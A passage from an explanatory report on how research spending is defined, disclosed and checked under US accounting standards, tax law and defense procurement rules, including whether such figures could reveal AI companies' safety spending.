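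Annual reports from three large technology companies show that the rule may reveal little about research. For the year ending in January 2025, Nvidia reported $116.2 billion of revenue and $82.9 billion of operating income for its computing and networking segment. It reported the entire $33.3 billion difference as "other segment items", which it said included product costs, pay, computing and engineering development. Investors could already calculate the $33.3 billion by subtraction, so the only new information was the description of what it included.

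Microsoft's report for the year ending in June 2025 gives the cost of revenue and operating expenses of each segment. Investors can now calculate each segment's gross margin, but not its research expense, which is combined with selling and administration in operating expenses. Microsoft reports its $32.5 billion of research expense only as a company-wide total.

Apple's segments are mostly geographic regions, and Apple doesn't deduct research expense when calculating their operating income. Its research expense, about $34.6 billion in the year ending in September 2025, therefore fails the third condition. Apple publishes the total, but the segment rule doesn't require the company to divide it among the segments.

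The three reports show that a company can spend tens of billions of dollars on research without having to disclose how much each segment spent. But three very large companies are not a representative sample, and the rule probably reveals more at small drug developers, whose executives often track spending on each drug.

FASB considered a stricter rule that would have required companies to disclose significant expenses in segment profit even if the decision maker never received them. It rejected the rule because companies would have had to prepare figures their managers didn't use, and the Board would have had to define each expense category. Some companies also worried that competitors would learn about their costs and margins, and asked to combine expenses into broader groups. The Board declined, saying that investors would probably find the detail useful if managers regularly received it.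 That is a good reason to disclose it, but it doesn't address the concern about competitors.

### Splitting a research line by what the company bought

FASB's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2024), also called ASU 2024-03, applies to the lines of the income statement. As Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* explains, the lines themselves stay the same. The company adds a table in the notes that divides each relevant line into these categories, where they apply:

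- purchases of inventory;
- employee compensation, including shares given to staff;
- depreciation;
- amortization of intangible assets;
- depletion and similar charges, mainly at oil, gas and mining companies.

An expense line is relevant if it contains any of the five expense categories, so a research line nearly always qualifies because it includes pay. The company reports the rest of the line as "other items" and describes its main contents, but doesn't have to give a separate amount for each one. It can use reasonable estimates throughout the table.

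The table must also include some costs that companies already have to disclose elsewhere. For example, if a company buys an unfinished drug rather than a whole business and expenses the price immediately, the table shows that amount separately. Readers can then distinguish a one-time purchase from an increase in the company's own research.

The table can also show that a partner paid for some of the work. In one of FASB's examples, a company's research line gives only the net expense of 57,235. The table lists total costs of 65,532, made up of 46,242 for pay, 1,454 for severance and 17,836 for other costs, then subtracts 8,297 that a partner reimbursed.

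The rule applies only to lines on the income statement, so a company that gives its research total only in the notes, as Anthropic could, doesn't have to split that total.

Now suppose an AI company does have a research line, and it comes to $1,000 million. Its table might look like this:

| Research expense | $ million |
|---|---|
| Employee compensation | 520 |
| Depreciation | 130 |
| Intangible asset amortization | 30 |
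| Other, mainly cloud computing, contractors and data | 320 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The table makes a research total easier to interpret. If research expense rises by $100 million the next year and depreciation accounts for $90 million of the increase, the company has probably added equipment rather than staff. An investor can also forecast pay and depreciation separately.

But the reader can't tell how much of the $320 million went to cloud computing. The pay figure also leaves out payments to contractors, which are in the "other" row, and any pay the company capitalized. If the company capitalizes engineers' pay as part of a software asset, the cost later appears as amortization or depreciation, and the company doesn't have to show that it was originally pay.

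The table doesn't show what the research was for, either. Two companies could publish exactly the same table while spending very different amounts on AI safety:

| $ million | Both companies report | Safety research at company A | Safety research at company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation | 520 | 30 | 200 |
| Depreciation | 130 | 5 | 50 |
| Intangible asset amortization | 30 | 0 | 0 |
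| Other | 320 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 400 |

Company B spends eight times as much on safety, but only the first column is public.

### Where rented compute appears

The cost of the same computing capacity can appear in different rows depending on how the company pays for it. The rule doesn't mention cloud fees, and they don't fit any of its five categories, so they would normally go in "other".

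| How the company gets its compute | Where the cost appears in the research table |
|---|---|
| It owns the chips | Depreciation |
| It has a finance lease | Depreciation or amortization, with the interest usually outside research |
| It has an operating lease | A separate row if all the company's operating lease cost is in the research line, otherwise "other" |
| It buys a cloud service | "Other" |

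Operating lease cost will rarely get its own row. A company has to show it separately only if all of it falls in a single line of the income statement. If the company leases chips for research and an office for its sales staff, the cost falls in two lines, and the cost of leasing the chips goes in "other". The same rule applies to short-term and variable lease costs.

A new contract can therefore change the table even if the research stays the same. Suppose $250 million of the company's "other" research costs is for cloud computing, and the company replaces that service with a finance lease on the same terms as in the earlier chip example. About $50 million a year then becomes interest. Depreciation rises from $130 million to $330 million, "other" falls from $320 million to $70 million, and research expense falls to $950 million. A reader might conclude that the company had bought a lot of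 equipment and cut its research slightly.

### Why the rule has only five categories

Investors told FASB in 2016 and again in 2021 that they wanted more detail about expenses. They found it hard to forecast a line that combined wages, materials and depreciation, because these costs respond differently to economic conditions. They also said companies define functions such as administration differently, so categories based on what a company bought would be easier to compare.

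Many companies objected to the cost. They said their systems often couldn't trace pay or depreciation through internal allocations and the merging of subsidiaries' accounts. Some added that investors rarely asked them for this information. Board member Fred Cannon acknowledged to CFO Dive that compliance "isn't going to be cheap" for many companies. Deloitte's *Implementation Activities Related to Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* also warns that companies may not readily have the necessary data.

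FASB responded by limiting the number of categories, allowing estimates and letting companies apply the rule only to future periods. It also dropped a proposed category for inventory and manufacturing expense that companies had found hard to separate. The Board judged that the benefits justified the costs, but acknowledged that it had no objective way to measure either.

Some Board members wanted companies to break down the "other" row further, using a size threshold. The Board rejected the idea after companies said it would force them to break down nearly all their expenses. The decision matters a great deal for AI companies because cloud computing, which may be one of their largest research costs, can stay in the "other" row.

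The Board had also considered basing the expense table on the figures managers use internally, as the segment rule does. Some companies told the Board that their internal breakdown was no more detailed than the one they already published. The Board also worried that the figures would not be comparable across companies.

The standard setter chose categories based on what a company bought, partly because deciding why a company incurred a cost is "subjective and can require significant judgment". If an employee divides her time between research and serving customers, all of her salary is employee compensation, but the company still has to decide how much of it to include in research expense. The new table therefore depends on the same judgments as the research total it divides.

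### When the tables will appear

Companies must publish the expense tables for annual periods beginning after December 15, 2026. A company with a calendar year will first do so in its annual report for 2027, published in early 2028, and must then include them in its interim reports from 2028. Deloitte notes that FASB clarified the interim date in January 2025 because some companies with other year-ends might have thought they had to start with a quarterly report.

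Some companies asked for a delay, but FASB's chair, Richard Jones, said on June 4, 2026 that the deadline had not changed (Bloomberg Law, *Accounting Leader Reiterates Corporate Expense Rules Deadline*, 2026). In July, *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual reporting* (Cohn, 2026) reported that Jones was preparing for a likely option to report twice a year. Companies that chose it would presumably publish interim tables once a year instead of three times.

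### The fuller breakdown that nonprofits publish

Together, the two rules can show what a company's research budget bought and which expenses its managers follow. Neither requires the company to say what the research was for, though the segment rule may reveal this if regular reports to the decision maker already group costs by purpose. For example, a company whose chief executive regularly gets a figure for safety spending might have to disclose it.

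US accounting rules already require nonprofits to divide the cost of each major program into categories such as salaries, rent and professional fees. FASB considered a similar requirement for businesses, but businesses repeatedly said it would be prohibitively expensive. A nonprofit laboratory that ran safety research as a major program would therefore have to report the program's cost by category, while a company doing the same work could include that cost in a single research total.

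## Research costs in US tax law

A US company has to recalculate its research costs for its tax return, using different definitions. Congress gives research favorable tax treatment because a company that invents something gets only part of the benefit, and would probably do too little research without help.

US tax law gives companies a deduction and a credit for research costs. A deduction lowers taxable income, so a $100 deduction saves $21 at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. A credit lowers the tax itself, so a $100 credit saves $100. Section 174 of the tax code and, since 2025, Section 174A set the rules for deducting research costs. Section 41 provides a credit for a narrower set of these costs.

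### What counts for the deduction and for the credit

The deduction covers research or experimental expenditures, which the accounting firm KPM describes in *Newly Released IRS Guidance On Navigating Research & Experimental Expenditures* as research and development costs "in the experimental or laboratory sense". Under Treasury regulations, the work must aim to resolve uncertainty about how to develop or improve a product or process. That is close to the book definition in ASC 730, but the two treat several costs differently, and the credit differs from both:

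| Cost | Research expense under ASC 730 | Research deduction | Research credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US engineers' pay for designing a new product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyers' fees for a patent application | No | Yes | No |
| Another company's patent, bought for one project | Yes | No | No |
| Depreciation on laboratory equipment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payroll software a company writes for itself | Usually no | Yes | Only if it passes an extra test of innovation |
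| Research by an outside contractor | Yes | Yes | Usually 65 percent of the cost |
| Research done abroad | Yes | Yes, but over 15 years | No |

Tax law and accounting rules probably differ most in how they treat software. The law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§174A Domestic Research or Experimental Expenditures* (2026), counts any amount a company spends on developing any software as a research cost. That includes spending on an airline's reservation system, which ASC 730 excludes, and on software that customers use over the internet, which companies usually account for under the internal-use rules. If training an AI model counts as developing software, as seems likely, an AI company may have much larger research costs on its tax return than in its accounts.

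To earn the credit, research must pass four tests. The *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, set them out:

1. The costs must qualify as domestic research costs under Section 174A.
2. The company must be trying to discover information that is technological in nature.
3. It must intend to use that information in a new or improved "business component", meaning a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention.
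4. Substantially all of the work must be part of a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

A company applies the tests to each component separately. It can't claim the credit for work after commercial production begins, research that someone else funds, or research in the social sciences. For projects that pass, only wages, supplies, payments to contractors and some computer rental costs count. The credit is a percentage of these costs above a base amount, so it mainly rewards growth in research.

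Under the computer rule, an AI company can count the cost of rented machines only if they are off its premises and it is neither their operator nor their primary user. Time on a shared cloud service could qualify, but a cluster that a provider reserves for one AI company might not. Depreciation on chips the company owns doesn't qualify.

A company also can't get the full benefit of both provisions for the same spending. It must reduce its research costs under Section 174A by the full amount of the credit unless it elects a smaller credit (KPMG, *Final updated instructions for Form 6765*, 2026).

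### When companies can deduct research

From 1954, a company could deduct its research costs immediately or, according to *Section 174 updates* from the National Science Foundation, spread them over at least 60 months. The 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act ended this choice for tax years beginning after 2021 and required companies to amortize domestic research costs over five years and foreign research costs over fifteen.

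Few people seem to have wanted this rule. Delaying deductions raises tax revenue in the early years, which helped offset the cost of tax cuts in the same law. The accounting professor Rebecca Lester told SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, that Congress included it "simply to make the math work" and expected to fix it before it took effect, but Congress didn't do so in time.

Suppose a firm has revenue of $1.2 million and spends $1 million on domestic research, with no other costs. The amortization rule treats all spending as if it happened halfway through the year, so in year 1 the firm deducts only $100,000, half of the 20 percent it would deduct for a full year.

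| Year 1, in dollars | Amortization | Full deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Research deducted on the tax return | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Taxable income | 1,100,000 | 200,000 |
| Tax owed at 21 percent | 231,000 | 42,000 |
| Research expense in the published accounts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Profit before tax in the published accounts | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Under amortization the firm owes more tax than it made in profit before tax. Its published research expense is $1 million under either tax rule, because ASC 730 requires it to expense the research. Its profit after tax is normally the same too. The $900,000 it hasn't yet deducted will save $189,000 of tax in later years, and if the firm expects enough future income to use those deductions, it records the $189,000 as a deferred tax asset. Subtracting that from the $231,000 of tax owed leaves a tax expense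 of $42,000, the same as in the other column, so only the firm's cash and balance sheet differ.

If revenue and spending stay the same, the firm deducts $300,000 in year 2, $500,000 in year 3, and the full $1 million from year 6 onward. By then it has paid $525,000 more in tax than it would have under full deduction, and it gets that money back only when its research spending falls.

Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, estimate that US corporations saved about $69 billion by deducting research costs in 2021, compared with $22.4 billion from the research credit. But companies can eventually deduct these costs whether they deduct them immediately or amortize them, so the incentive comes only from deducting them early. In the paper's example, amortization lowers the present value of the deductions from $63.8 million to $53.0 million,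 or by 17 percent. Applying that percentage to the $69 billion puts the value of early deduction at about $12 billion, roughly half that of the credit.

Congress restored the immediate deduction on July 4, 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act added Section 174A for tax years beginning after 2024. Grant Thornton's *Full expensing of domestic research permanent under OBBBA* notes that the change has no expiry date. A company can still choose to amortize domestic research over 60 months or more, starting in the month it first benefits from the work.

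Foreign research stays on the 15-year schedule, as Plante Moran's *OBBB restores expensing of domestic Section 174 R&E costs* (2025) points out. If the firm in the example did all its research abroad, it would deduct only about $33,000 in year 1 and owe $245,000 in tax. It would owe $42,000 if it did the same work in the United States.

### The costs left over from 2022 to 2024

When the new law took effect, companies still had three years of partly deducted research. If the example firm had the same revenue and costs in each of those years, it had deducted $900,000 of its $3 million by the start of 2025. It could treat the other $2.1 million in one of four ways:

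- continue amortizing it, which gives a deduction of $600,000 in 2025;
- deduct all of it in 2025;
- deduct half in 2025 and half in 2026;
- as a small business, apply the new rule back to 2022 and amend its old returns.

Only companies with average annual revenue of about $31 million or less could use the last option. It was clearly the best for this firm, bringing refunds of $441,000. With the other three, the firm would have more deductions than income in 2025 and would have to carry the excess forward. But it had to act by early July 2026 and, as EY (2025) explains, couldn't pick only the years that suited it.

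Deductions for 2025 are a poor guide to that year's research spending. A company that spent $1 million on research in 2025 could deduct $3.1 million for that year if it chose the second option.

Since 2023 the largest companies have also faced a minimum tax of 15 percent on an adjusted version of the profit in their published accounts. They had already expensed their 2022 to 2024 research in those accounts, so deducting the leftover costs lowered their regular tax but not their minimum tax. Suppose a company has $2 billion of profit under both systems before it deducts $1 billion of leftover costs. The deduction cuts its regular tax from $420 million to $210 million, but the company still owes the minimum of $300 million, so it saves only $120 million.

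In February 2026 the IRS addressed this in *Additional Interim Guidance Regarding the Application of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* (2026). According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, companies may now subtract the leftover costs from the profit used for the minimum tax as well. In the example, the minimum tax falls to $150 million and the company saves the full $210 million.

It was also still unclear that month whether a company could choose to amortize its new domestic research for some projects and not others. The AICPA (2026) asked the IRS to confirm that it could.

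### Did amortization reduce research?

Unlike the 1974 accounting rule, the 2022 tax rule reduced companies' cash without changing their reported research expense. If companies cut research in response, they probably did not do so because of how their accounts looked.

Cowx and colleagues used the rule's start date to compare two groups of companies from 2019 to 2022. Companies whose financial year ended in December 2022 had to amortize that year's research costs, while those whose year ended in September, October or November 2022 had another year under the old rule. They weighted the groups to make them similar in size, growth, debt and other respects. The December group's cash taxes rose by about 10 percentage points of pre-tax income relative to the other group's. Its research spending fell by 0.6 percent of total assets, a decline of about 4.5 percent from the average level.

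The cuts were deeper among the companies that the rule should have affected most. In the third of companies that did the most research for their size, research spending fell by 11.6 percent, or $18.0 billion in total. Companies short of finance also cut research, while those with easier access to money mostly maintained it and reduced share buybacks and capital spending instead. This suggests that the shortage of cash mattered more than the lower long-run return on research.

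The dollar totals are less reliable than the direction of the effect. An earlier draft, whose abstract the blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in November 2024, put the total at $12.2 billion. The 2025 draft also gives a total of $41.6 billion for all 918 companies in the December group, calculated by applying the average percentage cut to average assets. This figure is probably too high, because very large companies dominate average assets and are less likely to be short of finance. The comparison group had only 93 companies. When the researchers limited the December group to companies that had disclosed an effect from the rule, the estimated cut was the same size but no longer statistically significant.

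The study also measures research by the expense in published accounts. Between 2022 and 2024, companies had a reason to label borderline research as an ordinary cost, because they could still deduct ordinary costs immediately. Such relabeling could account for part of the fall.

There is much less evidence on whether companies moved their research. Cowx and colleagues found larger cuts at companies that operated only in the United States, but all of those companies' research fell under the five-year rule, so the result is little evidence about relocation. A company's total research expense doesn't show where it did the work. The Joint Economic Committee of Congress argues that limiting immediate deduction to US research encourages companies to innovate at home. The gap between $42,000 and $245,000 in the example makes that effect plausible, but it is still a prediction, since the rule is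 less than two years old. A 2009 study by Daniel Wilson gives the prediction some support, because it found that research tax credits offered by US states mostly moved research from one state to another.

The amortization rule unintentionally gave investors a new source of information. Cowx and colleagues found 570 companies that disclosed a deferred tax asset from the rule, worth $59 billion in total. Dividing such an asset by 21 percent gives the research costs the company has not yet deducted. For example, Bristol-Myers Squibb's $1.5 billion asset implies about $7.1 billion in undeducted costs. The information is temporary because these assets shrink as companies deduct the remaining costs.

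### How the IRS checks the label

Checking a claim for the research credit can require reviewing hundreds of projects. Since 2017 an IRS directive has offered large companies a shortcut that starts from the research expense in their audited accounts. The revised version, *Guidance for Allowance of the Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2020), is open to companies with at least $10 million of assets that follow US GAAP and show their research expense separately. In 2025 the IRS moved the directive into its staff manual.

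An IRS guide for examiners, *Revised ASC 730 Directive* (2021), describes the adjustments. For a company with $100 million of research expense they might look like this:

| Adjustment | $ million |
|---|---|
| Research expense in the audited accounts | 100.0 |
| Research abroad | −20.0 |
| Internal-use software | −10.0 |
| Depreciation, rent, travel and overhead | −12.0 |
| Payments to outside contractors | −8.0 |
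| Pay as recorded in the accounts | −40.0 |
| 95 percent of the $30.0 million taxable pay of researchers and their direct supervisors | +28.5 |
| Pay of more senior managers, up to a limit of 10 percent of the line above | +2.9 |
| Costs the IRS accepts for the credit | 41.4 |

The company must certify the calculation under penalty of perjury and keep its ledgers, contracts and employee lists for inspection. Examiners then accept the result as sufficient evidence, but this is not a legal finding that the work qualifies. The company can claim more, such as 65 percent of its payments to contractors, but examiners review the extra amount in the usual way.

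In its *FAQs* on the directive, the IRS defends its reliance on the accounts by saying that auditors oversee them and that falsifying research expense could amount to fraud. This defense is only partly convincing, because shifting $3 million from production to research might be immaterial to the audit but would still increase the credit. The certification and the records are better protection, because they concern the research figure itself. The IRS also says it would consider revising the directive if FASB significantly changed the rules for research expense, so FASB's current work on the definition could affect taxes too.

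Companies outside the directive will have to give much more detail in Section G, a new part of the form for claiming the credit (Form 6765), which is compulsory for tax years beginning after 2025. A company lists its business components, starting with the most expensive, until it has covered 80 percent of its qualifying costs or listed 50 components, and combines the rest. For each one, it reports the pay of people who did, supervised or directly supported the research, and the costs of supplies, rented computers and contractors. Most companies with no more than $1.5 million of qualifying costs and no more than $50 million of average revenue are exempt.

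This is close to the grid of costs by purpose and type that companies rarely publish, but it goes only to the IRS, which must keep tax returns confidential. Companies that use the directive can enter their whole adjusted book figure on a single line. If that line covers at least 80 percent of their qualifying costs, they don't have to list individual components, so some of the largest research spenders may report the least detail. The form sorts research by the product it is meant to improve. An AI company could list a new model as one component, with the cost of making it safer and the cost of making it more capable in the same row.

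## Defense contractors' independent research and development

The US government also checks research costs as a customer. When a defense contractor does research on its own initiative, it can charge part of the cost to its government contracts as overhead. The Department of Defense pays contractors about $4 billion to $5 billion a year this way, according to *Defense Science and Technology* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

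The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, defines these costs in section *31.205-18 Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs* (2026). Independent research and development costs are what a contractor spends on basic research, applied research, development or studies of possible new systems, when the work is neither sponsored by a grant nor required by a contract. Bid and proposal costs are what it spends preparing, submitting and supporting offers for contracts, whether or not a customer asked for them.

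The FAR defines development more narrowly than ASC 730 does. If a contractor invents a better way to cast rocket casings for use only in its own factory, the work can count as development in its published accounts but not under the FAR, because the contractor doesn't intend to sell the technique.

### Why the government pays a share

The government also pays contractors directly for research that it specifies, so contractors normally leave this work out of their published research expense. A company can also pay for research entirely from its own capital and hope to recover the money through higher profits. Independent research falls between these two arrangements because the contractor picks the project and its customers share the cost.

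A phone maker recovers its research costs through the price of its phones. A contractor paid its costs plus a fee can recover its research costs only if they count among the costs the customer pays. The Department of Defense also wants contractors to develop technology it hasn't thought to order. Many contractors have little choice but to work on things the department might buy, because it is their main or only customer.

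Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays a share of what the contractor actually spent. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides include an estimate of that share in the price, and the contractor normally bears the difference if it spends more.

### From a project to a contract

Cost Accounting Standard 420 (CAS 420), in *Part 9904*, of the federal contracting rules, sets out how a contractor calculates each share:

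1. The contractor identifies each research project and each proposal separately, though it can combine small ones.
2. It charges each project with its direct costs, such as engineers' pay and materials, and with a share of the overhead of the departments that do the work. It leaves out the business unit's general and administrative costs.
3. Each business unit adds up its projects in a pool. Projects that benefit several units go to the head office, which charges them to the units that benefit. If a project benefits the whole company, the head office normally divides it the same way as its other remaining costs.
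4. Each unit spreads its pool over all its contracts, including commercial ones, using the same base as for its general and administrative costs.

The contractor has to treat similar costs consistently. In one of the standard's examples, an engineering department that normally includes typing in its overhead charges several typists directly to a proposal. It can't do this, because it would never charge typing directly to a contract.

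Suppose a contractor has a radar unit and a satellite unit. The radar unit develops a new antenna for its own products and encryption software that both units will use. The satellite unit develops a solar panel. The head office divides its general costs 60 to 40 between the radar and satellite units, so it divides the cost of the encryption project the same way.

| $ million | Antenna | Encryption | Solar panel | Total |
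|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Overhead | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Project cost | 10 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| Radar unit's share | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Satellite unit's share | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A cost-reimbursement contract with the Navy makes up 60 percent of the radar unit's allocation base, and a commercial contract for airport radars makes up the rest, so the Navy pays $7.8 million of the unit's $13 million pool. The Air Force accounts for 20 percent of the satellite unit's base and pays $1 million of its $5 million pool. In total, the government pays $8.8 million of the $18 million, or 49 percent, though it chose none of the projects.

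If the airport contract had required the antenna project, the contractor would have charged all $10 million to that contract, and the Navy would have paid about $6 million less. The contractor has good reason to prefer classifying the work as independent when a commercial customer won't pay for development.

### Which costs the government accepts

Under the FAR, the government accepts independent research and proposal costs as overhead if they are allocable and reasonable, even if the research fails. A cost is allocable to a contract if the contract benefits from it or has some other fair connection to it. It is reasonable if a prudent person in a competitive business might have incurred it.

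A contractor generally can't charge this year's contracts for research it did in earlier years. The main exception is for a company that developed a specific product at its own risk, planning to recover the cost through sales. The company must be able to identify the product's total research cost and spread it reasonably over sales. It must also have had no government business during development, or have charged the government for research only through sales of specific products.

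The Department of Defense adds conditions for large contractors in *231.205-18 Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs*. A major contractor is one that charged more than $11 million of independent research and proposal costs to certain defense contracts in the previous year, counting only divisions that charged more than $1.1 million each. A major contractor must report every project that generated its research costs to the Defense Technical Information Center, which keeps a database of them. It must update the reports at least once a year, within three months of the end of its financial year, and when a project finishes.

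The department also pays no more than the total that the contractor's chief executive has determined will advance the department's future technology needs. Previously, projects had to be of potential interest to the department and fit one of seven categories, such as reducing the cost of weapons. Congress removed those categories from the law in 2016. The same year, the department began requiring major contractors to discuss a project with a defense official before starting it, but it dropped the requirement in 2018 after contractors complained about the burden. These changes gave contractors more freedom, but they also let an executive whose company receives the money judge whether the work is useful.

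### When another contract needs the research

The definition excludes work "required in the performance of a contract", and contractors and officials argued for decades about what that meant. A federal appeals court settled much of the argument in *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States* (Bryson, 2010).

In 1995 ATK, a rocket motor maker, decided that its Castor IVA-XL motor would sell better if it changed the design and test-fired the result. In February 1996 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries expressed interest in buying the motor for Japanese government rockets. Mitsubishi was willing to pay to adapt the motor to those rockets but refused to pay for the general upgrade. ATK began the upgrade in July 1997, a month after Mitsubishi signed a statement of work, and the final contract in 1998 didn't mention payment for it. ATK treated the upgrade as independent research, so it charged part of the cost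 to its government contracts.

A Defense Department official moved to disallow this in 1999. The government argued that ATK had to upgrade the motors to fulfill the Mitsubishi contract, so the contract required that work even though it didn't say so. It added that under ATK's reading, contractors could leave development out of commercial contracts and pass the cost to taxpayers. ATK replied that a contract requires only what its terms call for, and that the rule's drafters could have written "necessary" if they had meant everything a contractor needs to do.

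The court found that the wording was ambiguous and that its history did not resolve the ambiguity. In the early 1970s, the committee responsible for the rule had declined to limit the exclusion to work "specifically required" by a contract, as industry wanted, or to extend it to work "implicitly required", as the head of GAO wanted.

The court instead looked at bid and proposal costs, whose definition contains the same phrase. An official interpretation treated a proposal as part of an existing contract only if that contract specifically required it. The court saw no reason to read the same words differently for research, so it ruled for ATK.

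It also rejected the government's policy argument. If a $10 million upgrade will help sell motors under five contracts, the contractor could have to charge all $10 million to the first under the government's reading. Either that customer would pay for research that also benefits the others, or the contractor would lose money on the sale.

The ruling makes sense on these facts, because ATK had planned the upgrade for a wider market before Mitsubishi appeared. The government's worry about gaming is still reasonable, because a contractor and a commercial customer can both gain by leaving a development clause out of their contract, and a product nearly always has some other possible buyer. ATK's accounting practice offered some protection, since ATK charged research directly to a contract if no other work was likely to benefit. The government can also seek a special allocation when one contract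 benefits much more than the formula implies, but the contractor must agree.

In 2003, a lower court had reached the opposite result in a case against Newport News Shipbuilding, finding that a commercial contract to deliver ships implicitly required the design work. Crowell & Moring's *Design Effort Explicitly Excluded From Commercial Contract Work Qualified As IR&D* (2005) compared that decision with ATK's win at trial and suggested that the shipbuilder's less favorable facts had led to a worse interpretation of the law.

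The label affects rights to inventions as well as cost. Hogan Lovells (2006) explains that the government gets a permanent free license to inventions that a contractor makes while performing a government contract, but not to inventions from independent research, even though it paid part of the cost of that research.

### What audits and reviews found

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks contractors' estimated and actual costs, but contracting officers decide what the government will pay. Most of these officers work for a separate agency, whose engineers can also review the research itself. Auditors choose what to test according to risk, so they are more likely to look closely at a contractor whose research costs have jumped since last year.

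GAO reviewed agreements and recommendations on overhead rates finalized between October 2014 and February 2020, which included $14.4 billion of projected independent research costs. The department questioned about $630 million of these costs and eventually removed $202 million, or 1.4 percent of the $14.4 billion. Contractors often resolved questions about the rest by supplying more documents.

This low rate could mean that contractors mostly claim costs correctly, that they are careful because they expect an audit, or that the audits miss improper claims. GAO's figures don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude audits of costs that contractors had already incurred. DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025) provides some evidence that audits deter bad claims. It counts $4.2 billion of costs of all kinds that contractors withdrew from their claims that year, but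 they withdrew some of those costs only after an auditor had questioned them.

GAO also found that in 2020 DCAA was still instructing auditors, in its audit guidance, to exclude research that was necessary to perform a contract but not mentioned in it. The appeals court had rejected that reading ten years earlier, so some of the costs auditors questioned may have been legitimate.

The project database was less useful than the audits. An auditor who tests a project first checks that the contractor has registered it, and a missing entry makes the cost unallowable, so contractors have a strong reason to register their projects. But GAO reviewed more than 440 completed projects and found that many had an estimated cost of $1, and contractors didn't have to report the final cost. GAO considered the cost data too unreliable to use.

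GAO found that 38 percent of the 2,242 projects contractors completed in the 2018 financial year matched one of the Defense Department's ten technology priorities. That is a share of projects, although GAO's conclusions describe it as a share of research funding. GAO didn't have reliable costs, so it couldn't know how much money went to the priorities. In a sample of projects from 2014 to 2018, 67 percent aimed at incremental improvements, 14 percent aimed at riskier breakthroughs, and 19 percent had descriptions too vague to classify.

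The Lexington Institute objected that the priorities didn't exist when the projects began and that GAO hadn't looked at secret research. It also argued that closer alignment could make independent research less valuable. Contractors may well be most useful when they work on something the department hasn't yet recognized as important, so 38 percent isn't necessarily too low.

The department agreed to improve the database, and in June 2021 an official endorsed new fields for cost, type of research and links to priorities. GAO closed that recommendation as implemented. It left open a second recommendation, that the department review contractors' projects every year when planning its own research. In July 2023, officials still expected to revise the relevant instruction by that December.

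DCAA reported $7.87 billion of allowable independent research costs and $4.11 billion of bid and proposal costs for the 2023 fiscal year, together 8.2 percent of contractors' overhead. The figures cover only contractors that listed these costs separately in their claims. The research figure is higher than GAO's $4 billion to $5 billion partly because it covers a later year, and probably also because it includes costs that contractors charged to other customers.

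### The new procurement and accounting rules

The government began rewriting its purchasing rules in 2025, partly to attract companies that had avoided defense work. The rewritten chapter on contract costs keeps a section on independent research, as the contents list in Schwabe's *Part 31* (2025) shows.

In 2026 the Cost Accounting Standards (CAS) Board doubled the threshold for applying its full set of standards to a contractor, from $50 million to $100 million. The threshold for applying any of the standards to a contract rose from $7.5 million to $35 million, according to Reynolds in *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*.

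The higher thresholds may have little effect on research records, because the FAR applies most of CAS 420, including the requirement to track costs by project, even to contracts that the standards don't cover. Those contracts differ mainly in that they follow the FAR's own, similar rules for allocating general research costs.

The board also withdrew several standards to bring contract accounting closer to US GAAP. Crowell & Moring's *CAS Board Publishes Final Rule Rescinding CAS 404, 408, 409, and 411* (2026) lists four, including those on capitalizing and depreciating equipment, though the board moved some of their requirements elsewhere. Contractors may therefore calculate depreciation on a research laboratory differently, but they will still have to assign it to projects because CAS 420 is not among the four.

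A change in the defense act for the 2026 financial year could matter more, because it exempts "nontraditional" defense contractors from the FAR's cost rules, including its version of CAS 420. PubK's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules* cites an estimate that this could affect more than 90 percent of the defense industrial base. That figure probably reflects the number of companies more than the amount of research, since the largest traditional contractors are likely to stay under the old rules. The act also removes DCAA from the CAS Board starting in 2028.

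### What the customer's auditors add, and what they cost

A defense auditor can choose a single project from the contractor's research pool, ask for the records behind its cost, and read the contractor's contracts to see whether one of them required the work. An investor can't check individual projects from the published research total. The auditor also has a reason to care about errors too small to be material in the published accounts, because they can still make the government overpay.

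These checks are expensive and slow. DCAA had about 4,000 employees and $709 million of funding in the 2024 financial year, though its staff and budget covered audits of every kind of contract cost. Contractors also pay for their own record-keeping and charge some of that cost to the government as overhead. An audit of a year's actual costs took 204 days on average, and ATK waited 11 years from the official's notice to the final ruling.

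Only defense employees and service members with relevant jobs can search the project database, and contractors keep their descriptions short to protect commercial secrets. Project records like these could support a figure for AI safety spending, but defense auditors mainly look for costs that a contractor shouldn't have included and have much less reason to look for research that it left out.

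## How managers change the reported figure

Managers can overstate research spending or leave it out of the published accounts. They can also cut the research itself to raise profit, in which case the reported figure is low but accurate.

Managers can change the reported figure by relabeling other costs as research. This is a form of classification shifting, which moves a cost from one line of the income statement to another without changing total profit. They can also leave research unreported by including its cost in a broader line and giving no separate figure. A real cut in research spending changes the research itself as well as the reported figure.

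Suppose a company has sales of $100 million and does $12 million of research. The table shows what readers would see in each case, in millions of dollars:

| | Accurate accounts | Relabels 3 of production costs | Gives no research figure | Cuts research by 3 | Cuts research by 3 and relabels 3 of administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 60 | 57 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Research expense | 12 | 15 | Not shown | 9 | 12 |
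| Selling and administration | 18 | 18 | 30 | 18 | 15 |
| Profit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
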